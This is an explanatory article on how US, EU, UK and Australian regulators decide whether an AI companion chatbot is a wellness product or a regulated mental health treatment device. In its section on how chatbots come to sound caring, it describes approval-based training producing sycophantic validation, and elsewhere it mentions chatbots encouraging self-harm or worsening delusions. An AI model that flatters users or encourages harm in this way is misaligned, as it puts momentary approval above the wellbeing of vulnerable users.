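# Where emotional support ends and mental health treatment begins for AI companions

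## What is an AI companion, and what depends on calling it support or treatment?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. People tell companions about low moods, panic, broken sleep and sometimes thoughts of suicide, the same problems they take to doctors and therapists. US federal law nonetheless treats most companions as ordinary consumer software. But software offered as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and the company selling it generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). How a product is classified depends mainly on its intended use, which regulators infer from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker distributes it.

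### Four kinds of product

Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is a relationship companion. Users name a character, choose its looks and give it a role, such as friend, partner or mentor, and the conversation can continue for years. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI built for any task from coding to recipes, but many people also use it to talk about their worries.

Wysa is a wellness chatbot, a product for mental well-being whose maker does not claim that it treats a disorder. Users chat with a cartoon penguin about their mood and can try breathing exercises or techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to test unhelpful thoughts and change related habits. The company tells users that the app does not replace diagnosis or treatment.

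Rejoyn is a digital therapeutic, meaning software that a regulator has authorised as a medical device to treat a named condition. In 2024 the FDA authorised it, by prescription only, for adults with major depressive disorder who already take an antidepressant. Its six-week programme combines memory exercises using pictures of emotional faces with short lessons based on CBT. It is not a chatbot. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any AI-enabled device for mental health, according to its briefing paper for outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

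The FDA counted fewer than twenty authorised digital mental health devices, compared with tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health. Most products on sale are wellness apps that the agency has never reviewed, and it acknowledges that users may not know the difference between these and authorised devices.

These categories also overlap. Someone who gives ChatGPT a name and a personality and talks to it every night has turned a general-purpose chatbot into a companion, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

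### How many people use them

Surveys give very different counts, mostly because they ask about different things. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for emotional support or advice" and, separately, "for companionship". Ten per cent of all adults said yes to the first and 4 per cent to the second, or 20 and 8 per cent of chatbot users. The share is higher among adults under 30, one in five of whom get emotional support from chatbots, according to a Pew chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

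In the same survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of adults use ChatGPT and 3 per cent use Character.ai, a service where users talk to invented characters. They did not ask which product people turn to for comfort, but because so many more people use ChatGPT, much of that comfort probably comes from products that nobody designed to provide it.

Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina report a much higher figure. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) had the polling firm YouGov screen about 4,000 internet-using US adults in May 2026, and classed 27 per cent of them as "companion users". This broad category includes people who use chatbots for entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic conversation (Elon University, *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*). Only a third of these users, or about 9 per cent of internet-using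 adults, consider their chatbot a friend (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 2026). That share is much closer to Pew's numbers. Pew's 10 per cent seems the better guide to how many adults would say they seek emotional support from a chatbot.

AI companionship is more common among young people. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published online surveys of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether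 something else explains both. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

### How a chatbot comes to sound caring

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how words relate to one another. Given a message, the model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. If the message is "I can't face work and I've stopped sleeping", words of sympathy get high probabilities because people in the training text often answered such messages with sympathy. Developers strengthen this tendency by training the model further on sample conversations written in the manner they want. The model cannot detect that a user has lost weight or is slurring words unless someone types it or the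 product also takes in images or sound.

A developer can change how a companion talks without retraining the model. Before the user's first message, the developer gives the model instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally never sees. One developer might write "You are Maya, an affectionate friend who has missed the user all day." Another might write "Guide the user through CBT exercises, do not diagnose, and give the crisis line if the user mentions suicide." The same model will reply quite differently to the same message under these two prompts. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, so a developer can move a product's conversation from small talk to something that closely resembles therapy, or back, in an afternoon.

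Memory works in a similar way. The model typically keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the text the model processes. A reply on Thursday can then mention the meeting the user was dreading on Monday, which gives users a sense that someone knows them. The notes include clinically useful details, such as how many nights the user has slept badly, only if the developer chose to save them.

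Training on user approval changes the model itself. Companies collect ratings of replies, for instance by asking people which of two answers they prefer or by recording clicks on a thumbs-up button. They use the ratings to train a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply, then adjust the chatbot to make replies with high predicted scores more likely. People tend to rate both warmth and agreement highly, so this method can produce sycophantic validation, in which the chatbot approves of a user's beliefs, feelings or plans because people rate approval highly, even when an honest or caring answer would question them. Ratings record how users felt about a reply when they read it, but they don't measure how those users were doing a month later, as a clinical trial would.

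### What clinicians mean by disorder, diagnosis and treatment

The FDA takes its definition of a mental disorder from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A disorder involves a clinically significant disturbance in how someone thinks, behaves or regulates emotion, along with serious distress or difficulty functioning socially or at work. Grief is painful, and so is dread of a bad manager, but neither is a mental disorder in itself.

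Diagnosis means checking a person's symptoms against published criteria. For major depressive disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms, such as disturbed sleep. The patient must have at least five over the same two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a thyroid problem or a history of mania. The cut-off is partly a convention, because distress and disorder lie on a continuum. Someone with four symptoms may suffer as much as someone with five and still not qualify. Any legal boundary that relies on this medical one is therefore partly a convention too.

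Treatment involves more than a helpful conversation. As the FDA describes psychiatric care, clinicians evaluate the patient thoroughly, then check at intervals whether symptoms are easing and daily functioning is improving. They are also expected to explain the options, follow up, and notice early when someone needs a higher level of care or may come to harm. For depression, the regular check is often the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27.

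Comfort is meant only to make someone feel less bad or less alone for now. Advice is a suggested way to deal with a problem, which the person can judge for themselves. Peer support comes from someone who has lived through a similar illness or addiction. Many US states certify peer supporters, who may work alongside clinicians but do not diagnose.

Support and treatment overlap a great deal in practice, because therapists comfort people too. Clinicians regard the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between a patient and a therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks, as part of what makes therapy work. Warmth therefore cannot distinguish treatment from support. Better candidates are assessment, a plan, repeated measurement and the presence of a person accountable for the result. The FDA had not settled the matter either, and asked its advisers to expand on the distinction between formal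 therapy and what it called "eclectic therapeutic content".

### One message, three replies

Suppose someone writes, "I can't face work and I've stopped sleeping." A friend might answer, "That sounds horrible. Come over tonight, I'll cook, and you don't have to talk about it." The friend offers company and accepts the account without question, and nobody expects the friend to work out what is wrong.

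A coach might write, "Which part of work do you dread most? Pick one small task for tomorrow, leave your phone in the kitchen at eleven, and tell me on Friday how it went." This plan and follow-up may be all the person needs, but they assume a basically healthy client with a practical problem.

A therapist would probably ask questions before giving advice: "How long has this been going on? When you don't sleep, are you exhausted, or do you have plenty of energy? Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" Each answer affects what the therapist does next. Three bad nights before a deadline call for a different response than three bad weeks. A person who barely sleeps and feels full of energy may be having a manic episode, and an antidepressant on its own can make mania worse. Limiting time in bed to roughly the hours the patient actually sleeps, a standard technique for insomnia, can also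 make mania worse. The therapist asks about suicide to find out whether the person needs help today.

A language model can produce any of these replies and switch between them within a single chat, so the wording of a reply is a poor test of whether treatment is taking place. A chatbot can produce the therapist's question about suicide even if its developer has built nothing to handle a "yes". It then matters whether the product has a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help.

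### What changes with the label

The table gives the usual position in the United States. The entries on evidence, harm reports and prescriptions follow the FDA.

| | Sold as support | Authorised as treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | None that the FDA must review, for a low-risk wellness product | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, typically including a randomised trial |
| Reporting of harm | No duty under medical-device law | The maker must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA |
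| Who may offer it | Any company, though some states restrict offering therapy through AI | A company that meets the FDA's requirements; most products need a prescription |
| What the maker may claim | Help with stress, mood or healthy habits, but not treatment of a disorder | Treatment of the condition, and for the patients, that the authorisation covers |
| Privacy duties | Consumer-protection law and some state health-data laws | The same, plus federal medical-privacy law when the maker handles data for a clinic or insurer |
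| Insurance payment | Rare; the user or an employer usually pays | Possible, but not guaranteed |

Whether a product is called support or treatment largely determines what evidence it needs and what claims its maker can make. Privacy depends more on who holds the data. HIPAA, the main federal medical-privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. It usually does not cover what a user tells a companion app, and it may not cover data that a patient gives directly to the maker of an authorised product.

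Of the benefits makers expected from authorisation, payment has disappointed them most. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, introduced billing codes for some digital mental health treatments in 2025, but private insurers can still refuse to pay. Pear Therapeutics, which won the first FDA authorisation for a prescription digital therapeutic in 2017, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after many insurers declined to pay for its products. A maker that can sell much the same conversation as a wellness product avoids the cost of a trial and doesn't have to wait for an insurer to agree to pay, so it has a strong incentive to call its product support.

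One argument for leaving the support side alone is that people do not need a licence to console one another. The FDA also puts the number of US adults with a mental illness at 57.8 million, many of whom do not get consistent treatment, and requiring a trial before any software could comfort a sad user would take cheap help away from some of them. The argument against is that a user who has not slept for a month cannot tell from the conversation whether anyone has tested the product. Which argument is stronger depends on whether the legal label follows differences that matter to users: what the product does when they are wrong, when they cannot stop using it, and when they are in danger.

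## How does the FDA separate a wellness product from a medical device?

The FDA first considers whether the maker intends a medical use, then whether Congress has excluded that kind of software from the agency's authority, and finally whether the risk is high enough to justify enforcing the rules. Developers go through these steps for each function of a product, according to the FDA's online guide page *Is the Software Function Intended For a Medical Purpose?* A companion with a chat window, a sleep diary and a depression questionnaire could therefore have one function that is a device and two that are not.

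### The device definition

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main US law on medical products. Section 201(h) defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that meets at least one of three conditions. The first, a listing in the official US drug compendia, hardly matters for software. The other two depend on the article's intended use. It is a device if it is intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It is also a device if it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body and does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do.

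Software can meet this definition on any platform. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a light. The app is not a device if its maker intends it for general illumination, but it is one if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, even if the code is identical.

The condition about bodily functions is very broad. Calming someone down arguably affects a function of the body, so a literal reading could make many relaxation apps medical devices.

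### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

Congress dealt with much of this problem in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(B), which excludes software from the device definition if its intended use is both "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of a disease or condition. "Unrelated" is a strict requirement. An app for sleeping better easily meets it, but one for sleeping better with bipolar disorder probably does not.

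Some companions do not need the exclusion, because software that does not meet the definition of a device is already outside the FDA's authority, as the agency told its advisers in 2025. A chatbot that a company offers purely as a friend, with no reference to health, falls outside that definition much as a video game does.

### How the FDA infers intended use

Both the definition and the exclusion depend on intended use, which the FDA establishes under 21 CFR 801.4. *Meaning of intended uses*, the regulation's current text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines the term as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include what they say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. In two criminal cases that the FDA describes in the Federal Register's *Regulations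 Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), judges told jurors to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended.

The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021, saying they reflected its existing practice. Some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, because sellers could then escape regulation by omitting claims or printing false disclaimers. It cited a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption"; the defendants were convicted despite the label. In another case, a manufacturer argued that its surgeons' gloves were not for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for medical use, and the court held that they were devices. A companion app's notice that it does not replace therapy is therefore useful evidence for its maker, but other evidence could outweigh it.

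These precedents apply less clearly to conversation. Most involve drugs or physical equipment, where a laboratory can identify an active ingredient or an engineer can measure a part. The FDA accepted in the Federal Register that claims may matter more for a product such as honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. A court once held that honey was a drug because the seller promoted it as a cure-all. A supportive chat is closer to honey than to an undeclared prescription drug, at least until someone shows that it has a clinical effect. That is probably why claims matter most in practice.

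Chatbot developers write part of a product's design in plain English, in the system prompt. A prompt that reads "if the user seems depressed, take them through a course of CBT" would be about as direct as evidence of design can get. The law firm Sidley noted in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) that internal company documents and claims that were never made public can also count as evidence. A product's name can be evidence too. The FDA gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm", and a companion called "DepressionCoach" would invite the same inference.

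### What a maker's knowledge can prove

Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can infer that a company intends its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises if the company knows people use it for that purpose. Any company with a popular AI companion will learn that some users rely on it for depression or panic, whatever its store page says.

Doctors often prescribe authorised products for uses that the FDA has not authorised. Under an exception in the regulation, a product does not acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows about this. The exception covers only medical products already legally on the market, and only when health care providers use or prescribe them. The FDA confirmed in a footnote to the 2021 rule that its position does not extend to products with no authorised medical use. A companion app that customers use to treat their own depression meets neither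 condition.

Losing that protection lets the FDA weigh what the company knew along with the other evidence, but doesn't by itself make the companion a device. The agency allows that one piece of evidence may sometimes be decisive. Still, it seems unlikely to treat a companion as a device based on the company's knowledge alone, since makers of running shoes also know that some customers run to keep depression away. A company that noticed many users having panic attacks and then built a panic mode for them would face a much greater risk, because it would have designed the feature in response to what it knew.

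OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product rather than a medical device. Under its 2022 software policy, the FDA does not treat a phone company as a device maker merely because its phones can run medical apps, and it does not regulate general tools such as note-taking software. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a phone displays another company's therapy app, while ChatGPT produces the advice itself.

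### Three possible outcomes

The FDA's device rules do not apply to a function that falls outside the definition of a device or within one of the definition's exclusions. The agency's examples of such functions include daily motivational tips that "reduce stress and promote a positive mental outlook".

Other software may legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low, a policy called enforcement discretion. The first example on the FDA's online list is software that helps people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions, such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, keep up their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day" technique or audio messages to play when anxiety rises. The list also includes software that gives motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. The general criterion, given in the FDA's *Does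 Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, is that the software helps people manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions".

The FDA concentrates its oversight on devices that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended. These include software that analyses a patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Makers of new mental health treatments of this kind normally have to go through FDA review before selling them.

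The skill-of-the-day example does not fit chatbots well. A skill of the day can be a card or recording that every user receives. If a user tells a chatbot about a panic attack on a train and it picks an exercise for that situation, the response is much closer to a patient-specific recommendation. The FDA published its software policy in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has not settled how the example applies to open-ended conversation. Questions about the line between wellness products and lower-risk devices came up again when the agency's advisers met in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026).

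Enforcement discretion is also weaker protection than exclusion. The FDA says only that it does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time," and it can change that policy by revising a guidance document. Removing the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software would take an act of Congress.

### The General Wellness guidance

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January 2026, is the document an AI companion company is most likely to rely on. In it, the FDA says it has no plans to investigate whether a low-risk general wellness product is legally a device or, if it is one, whether it follows the device rules. If a product qualifies, it therefore makes little practical difference to the company whether the product falls outside the definition of a device or is a device under enforcement discretion. The FDA adds that qualifying does not show that a product is safe or effective.

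To qualify as a general wellness product, a product must have only general wellness uses and present a low risk to users and other people. The FDA accepts general health claims that mention no disease if they concern one of seven areas: sleep, stress and relaxation, self-esteem, mental acuity, physical fitness, weight or sexual function. The table pairs some of the FDA's examples of acceptable claims with examples of claims it does not accept.

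| Acceptable as a wellness claim | Not acceptable |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Encourages healthy eating | Treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia |
| Helps with weight loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Improves concentration or problem-solving | A computer game that diagnoses or treats autism |

A wellness product may also mention a disease, within limits. The maker may link a healthy habit to a lower risk of a chronic condition, or to living well with one, if the link is generally accepted. The FDA considers a link generally accepted when peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional health organisations describe it. The link must also be "specifically expressed" as something that "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the condition.

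In one of its examples, the FDA accepts the claim that software for tracking sleep, work and exercise, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety", but it rejects a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. Under the accepted claim, the user's habits help with anxiety and the software only records them, while under the rejected claim the software itself treats a disorder. But a customer with an anxiety disorder might well buy either product for the same reason. The FDA also accepts an example closer to what wellness chatbots do, in which software coaches breathing and relaxation, which may help people live well with migraine.

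One passage in the guidance seems to contradict these examples. In a discussion of wearable sensors, the FDA writes that products are not general wellness products if their labelling or functions include "references to specific diseases, clinical conditions, or diagnostic thresholds". Taken literally, this would disqualify the claims about anxiety and migraine that the guidance accepts a page earlier. The sensible reading is that the passage applies only to products that measure the body, but the FDA did not write that limit into the sentence.

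The final parts of the document present these criteria as a sequence of questions. A maker whose claims concern only general health skips to the question about risk. A maker that mentions a disease must first show that the link between healthy living and the disease is well accepted and that the claim is correctly worded. A product that passes every step is only "likely" to qualify as a wellness product, and the FDA tells the maker to check it against the examples.

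None of the FDA's nine worked examples involves a conversation. The closest is software that plays music to "soothe and relax" and "manage stress", which the FDA says is not a device. Another example is a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show people how food affects them. The FDA accepts that claim but still excludes the product from the wellness category because its tiny needles penetrate the skin, which makes the technology too risky.

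### What changed from 2019

The previous version dated from September 2019, and the changes have little to do with companions. The law firm Honigman compared the two versions in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) and found that the two kinds of permitted claim and most of the examples had stayed the same. The main addition concerns wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. These can now qualify as wellness products if the maker intends them only for wellness and has validated any values that resemble clinical ones. The FDA also set conditions under which a product may suggest that a user see a professional. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new version does not specifically address AI-enabled products.

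The change on blood pressure bears indirectly on companions. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a wrist-worn tracker, about its daily blood pressure estimates. Whoop regarded them as wellness information. The FDA said such estimates are "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature had a medical purpose whatever the company called it. Six months later the agency listed a wristband that reports blood pressure as an example of a wellness product. *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary by medical-device company lawyer Alexandra Sumner, reports that practitioners see a direct contradiction. Sumner expects classification to depend less on the data a product collects and more on what the company claims the data can do.

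If the reasoning in the Whoop letter holds, it could apply to a companion that gives users the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and reports a score, even under a label such as "check in with yourself". The questionnaire is at least as closely tied to depression as a blood pressure reading is to hypertension. But the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions, so the agency might not review this companion.

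### Companionship and loneliness are not on the list

None of the seven areas of wellness claims covers friendship, companionship or loneliness. But a company that simply offers a friend does not need the wellness policy, because it makes no health claim.

The line is less clear when a company promises to make people less lonely. Loneliness is not a mental disorder, but section 201(h) also covers "other conditions", and the FDA has not said in the guidance whether loneliness is one. It is also unclear whether the list of seven areas is complete. In the main text, the FDA writes that claims in this group "relate to" the seven areas, which suggests a closed list, but in the questions at the end it writes that such claims "include" them, which leaves room for more. The maker could also argue that regular social contact is part of a "healthy lifestyle", the broader phrase Congress used in the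 statute. That argument seems fairly good for an app that prompts people to call their friends. It is weaker for an app offered as a friend, because the maker would have to show that talking to software is a healthy habit.

The simplest way for a company to avoid the problem without changing its product is to replace "feel less lonely" with "manage stress" or "boost self-esteem", both of which the FDA accepts.

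### Psychological harm and the risk questions

The FDA treats a product as low risk only if it is not invasive, is not implanted, and does not rely on an intervention or technology that could threaten anyone's safety without specific regulatory controls, "such as risks from lasers or radiation exposure." The agency's examples of products that fail this test include sunlamps, implants, a skin laser, a brain stimulator and a fitness test that draws blood. The agency does not mention psychological harms such as dependence, worsening delusions or encouragement to self-harm.

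The open-ended question about interventions and technology could cover these harms, because the risks it lists after "such as" are only examples and "safety" is not limited to bodily injury. If a user kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to, that is a safety failure in any ordinary sense of the word. The FDA has also told its advisers that generative AI devices may produce inappropriate content, and that patients' symptoms may worsen while they use them. It was discussing medical devices, but a wellness chatbot may run on the same model.

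However, the dangers in the FDA's examples in the guidance are all physical, such as burns, infection or a ruptured implant. The agency also accepts that a workout tracker presents risks, such as inaccuracy, but concludes that the technology is safe enough "in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". If it reasoned the same way about companions, the absence of a medical claim would itself lower the assessed risk, and the risk test would add little to the test of intended use.

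A product that fails the risk questions loses the FDA's promise not to examine it, but that does not make it a device. The agency would still have to show a medical intended use, and an app that offers only friendship has none. Congress's exclusion for software whose only purpose is a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease contains no risk test. The Congressional Research Service summarises the policy as requiring all products to be low risk, but the FDA cannot use non-binding guidance to add a condition to a statute. The risk questions therefore matter mainly for companions that mention a disease and depend on enforcement discretion, such as one whose maker claims that it may help people live well with anxiety. The FDA could not regulate a companion that worsened delusions if its maker mentioned only friendship or stress.

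The FDA also advises makers to consider whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. It gives the example of external devices for maintaining an erection. Sexual function is an acceptable wellness area, but the agency has specific rules for these devices, so they are not low risk. A companion that delivers CBT lessons might fail in the same way, because it closely resembles computerised behavioural therapy, which the FDA regulates. But the FDA calls that category "Computerized Behavioral Therapy Devices for Psychiatric Disorders". A companion whose maker mentions no disorder is arguably a different type of product, so the comparison again depends on the maker's claims.

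Whoop's position was different because, as Honigman explains, the FDA defines blood pressure monitors by the signal they produce, with no mention of a disease. The FDA could define a future category for therapeutic chatbots the same way, by what the chatbot does. The agency has begun to consult on generative AI devices and took comments on a paper about them until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The law firm Hall Render stresses in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the paper changes no policy.

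### One companion, six descriptions

Suppose a company sells an AI companion called Robin that chats like an affectionate friend, remembers what users say and asks how they slept. When someone sounds upset, it suggests a walk or a breathing exercise. Its system prompt mentions no disorder. Over a year, the company changes only the app store description.

| Store description | Likely classification | Confidence |
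|---|---|---|
| "A friend who listens" | Not a device | High |
| "Feel less lonely" | Probably not a device | Moderate |
| "Relax and manage everyday stress" | Not a device | High |
| "Encourages sleep and breathing habits which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Enforcement discretion | Moderate |
| "Coping skills for people diagnosed with depression, alongside their usual care" | Enforcement discretion, or a device that needs review | Low |
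| "Treats depression" | A device that needs review | High |

A more medical promise does not always make a product more likely to be regulated as a device. "Relax and manage everyday stress" is more of a health claim than "feel less lonely", but it more clearly qualifies as a wellness claim because the FDA names stress management as an acceptable area for wellness products and gives relaxing music as an example.

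The anxiety description uses the FDA's own wording, and Robin asks about sleep and suggests breathing exercises. But those habits may not be what the company is really selling. If most users spend an hour a night confiding in Robin and never try an exercise, the FDA could decide that the description does not match the product. It could also ask whether an hour of intimate conversation is an "intervention" that needs regulatory controls.

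"Coping skills for people diagnosed with depression" is the hardest to classify. It has the same audience and purpose as the skill-of-the-day example, and "alongside their usual care" makes clear that Robin does not replace treatment. But Robin chooses its suggestions based on what a particular depressed person has just told it. An FDA reviewer could see that as coaching or as a treatment suggestion, and the published examples support either view, so lawyers might reasonably give different advice to two companies with identical products.

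Claiming that Robin "treats depression" would make it a medical device rather than a wellness product. The company would need FDA authorisation before selling Robin on that basis, even though the model, the prompt and the conversations would be the same as when Robin was "a friend who listens".

If the company sold Robin as a treatment for a year and then went back to calling it "a friend who listens", its old advertisements and internal emails would still be evidence of what it meant Robin to do. The FDA used this kind of evidence in a 2012 letter about an imported product with a psychoactive component, which it cites in the Federal Register. The agency relied partly on a pattern of deletions from the importer's website.

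## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia draw the line?

Outside the United States, the company selling Robin would still have to start with the product's purpose. The European Union infers this almost entirely from the company's documents. The UK regulator also considers what the software does and how people use it. Australia exempts some mental health software even if it treats a disorder.

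### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. Article 2 defines a product's intended purpose as its use "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer" in the label, the instructions, promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention the product's design or what the maker knows about its customers, both of which the FDA can count as evidence. A company's system prompt would therefore probably count for less in the EU than in the United States.

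Under Recital 19, one of the explanatory passages before the Regulation's binding articles, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. OpenAI therefore has a more direct argument in Europe than in the United States that ChatGPT is not a device, and the makers of most companions can rely on the well-being exclusion. But the recital does not define well-being or list acceptable claims as the FDA does, so a company that wants to mention anxiety has less guidance.

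The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives, gives more detail in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which it revised in June 2025. One step in the guidance excludes software that only stores, archives or communicates data, or runs a simple search. A chatbot that composes replies clearly does more than that, so the remaining question is its purpose. The consultancy OpenRegulatory concludes in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) that the answer depends "almost entirely" on what the maker claims the software does.

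The 2025 revision of MDCG 2019-11 adds little for chatbots. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes, although the MDCG refined the scope to include AI. The certification company NSF, in *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025), lists new guidance on software for preventing disease, which would matter to a company selling an AI companion as a way to prevent depression.

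Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the Regulation sets its risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible deterioration (class III). Most other software is in class I. Makers can certify class I products themselves, but higher classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the rules.

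Read literally, Rule 11 may leave a chatbot that takes someone through CBT in class I, because the chatbot delivers treatment but doesn't inform anyone's decision about it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reads the rule more broadly in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, which covers the EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. The agency expects almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device to be at least class IIa. A notified body could argue for class III if bad advice from a chatbot might contribute to a suicide.

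### The United Kingdom

Under MHRA guidance first published in February 2025, mental health software is a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality.

To have a medical purpose, software must perform a clinical task and target a clinical condition or symptom. The MHRA defines clinical tasks broadly, including tracking symptoms and teaching coping skills as well as treatment by an "AI therapist". Most wellness chatbots perform some task of this kind, so whether they have a medical purpose usually depends on the second requirement. An app that tracks anxiety levels meets that requirement, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not.

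A product can meet the second requirement even if its maker mentions only "low mood", as long as the maker implies that it suits people whose symptoms a clinician could diagnose. The MHRA looks for this implication in advertising and social media, and in whether the National Health Service (NHS) uses or recommends the product. A wellness app is also more likely to fall under the rules if it gives users the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and lets everyone continue, whatever their score. A company could therefore strengthen its case for staying outside the rules by turning away the highest scorers, who may need help most.

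Several of the MHRA's examples concern small changes in wording. An app for poor sleep has no medical purpose if the maker limits it to problems below the clinical level, but it does if the maker also offers it to people with insomnia disorder or says that better sleep can prevent depression. An app that reduces stress in people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, because it is specifically for people with a diagnosed condition.

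In another example, an app's website promises only better well-being, but its maker suggests on social media that it lowers the risk of depression, or healthcare professionals regularly recommend it for moderate depression. The MHRA tells the maker either to follow the device rules or to remove the medical suggestions and make sure that professionals do not recommend the app and nobody uses it for a medical purpose. A company with a popular companion could not fully meet that last condition, because it cannot stop depressed people from confiding in the product. It is unclear how strictly the MHRA would enforce that condition against a company that had made no medical suggestion itself.

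The functionality test concerns how the software processes information. Functionality is low if the software only stores or passes on information, shows fixed content, or makes a calculation users can easily check. It is high if the software personalises its output, makes calculations users can't easily check, or uses AI to process information. The table pairs some of the MHRA's examples.

| Low functionality | High functionality |
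|---|---|
| A fixed sign-up form | A generative AI chatbot that collects the sign-up details |
| Ten fixed lessons that the user picks like chapters in a book | An exercise in which the user writes a distressing thought on a leaf and watches it float away |
| Messages passed unchanged to a human coach | An "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies to the user |
| A PHQ-9 score that a typical user can check | A PHQ-9 graph that flags unusually high scores |

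The functionality test can only exclude products from the device rules. For example, a fixed CBT course for major depression has a medical purpose but is not a device because its functionality is low. An AI companion always has high functionality, so its classification again depends on whether it has a medical purpose.

Great Britain still uses risk classes from an older EU directive, which are less strict for therapy software than the EU's current ones. Software that directly diagnoses a condition is in class IIa, and software used by the public may be in that class even if its diagnosis is only tentative. But a chatbot that treats depression without diagnosing it would probably be in class I, so its maker could certify it and register it with the MHRA without an outside body approving it first.

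Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation, and many app stores treat the UK as a single market. The MHRA therefore tells makers that use these stores to meet both sets of rules. This probably puts many therapy apps in class IIa anyway.

The MHRA's latest revision, in July 2026, changed only the wording of an example about software that transcribes consultations, so the entry on AI companions is unchanged. In February 2026 the agency issued public advice on using mental health apps safely, and BACP, a professional body for therapists, welcomed its instructions on reporting harmful technology. A second phase of the MHRA's project on mental health software began in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028. The UK is also replacing its device rules, and the MHRA has not yet decided how the new rules will classify software.

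### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also starts with the maker's intended purpose, and it applies the same test to chatbots as to other software. A product intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a mental health condition is likely to be a medical device.

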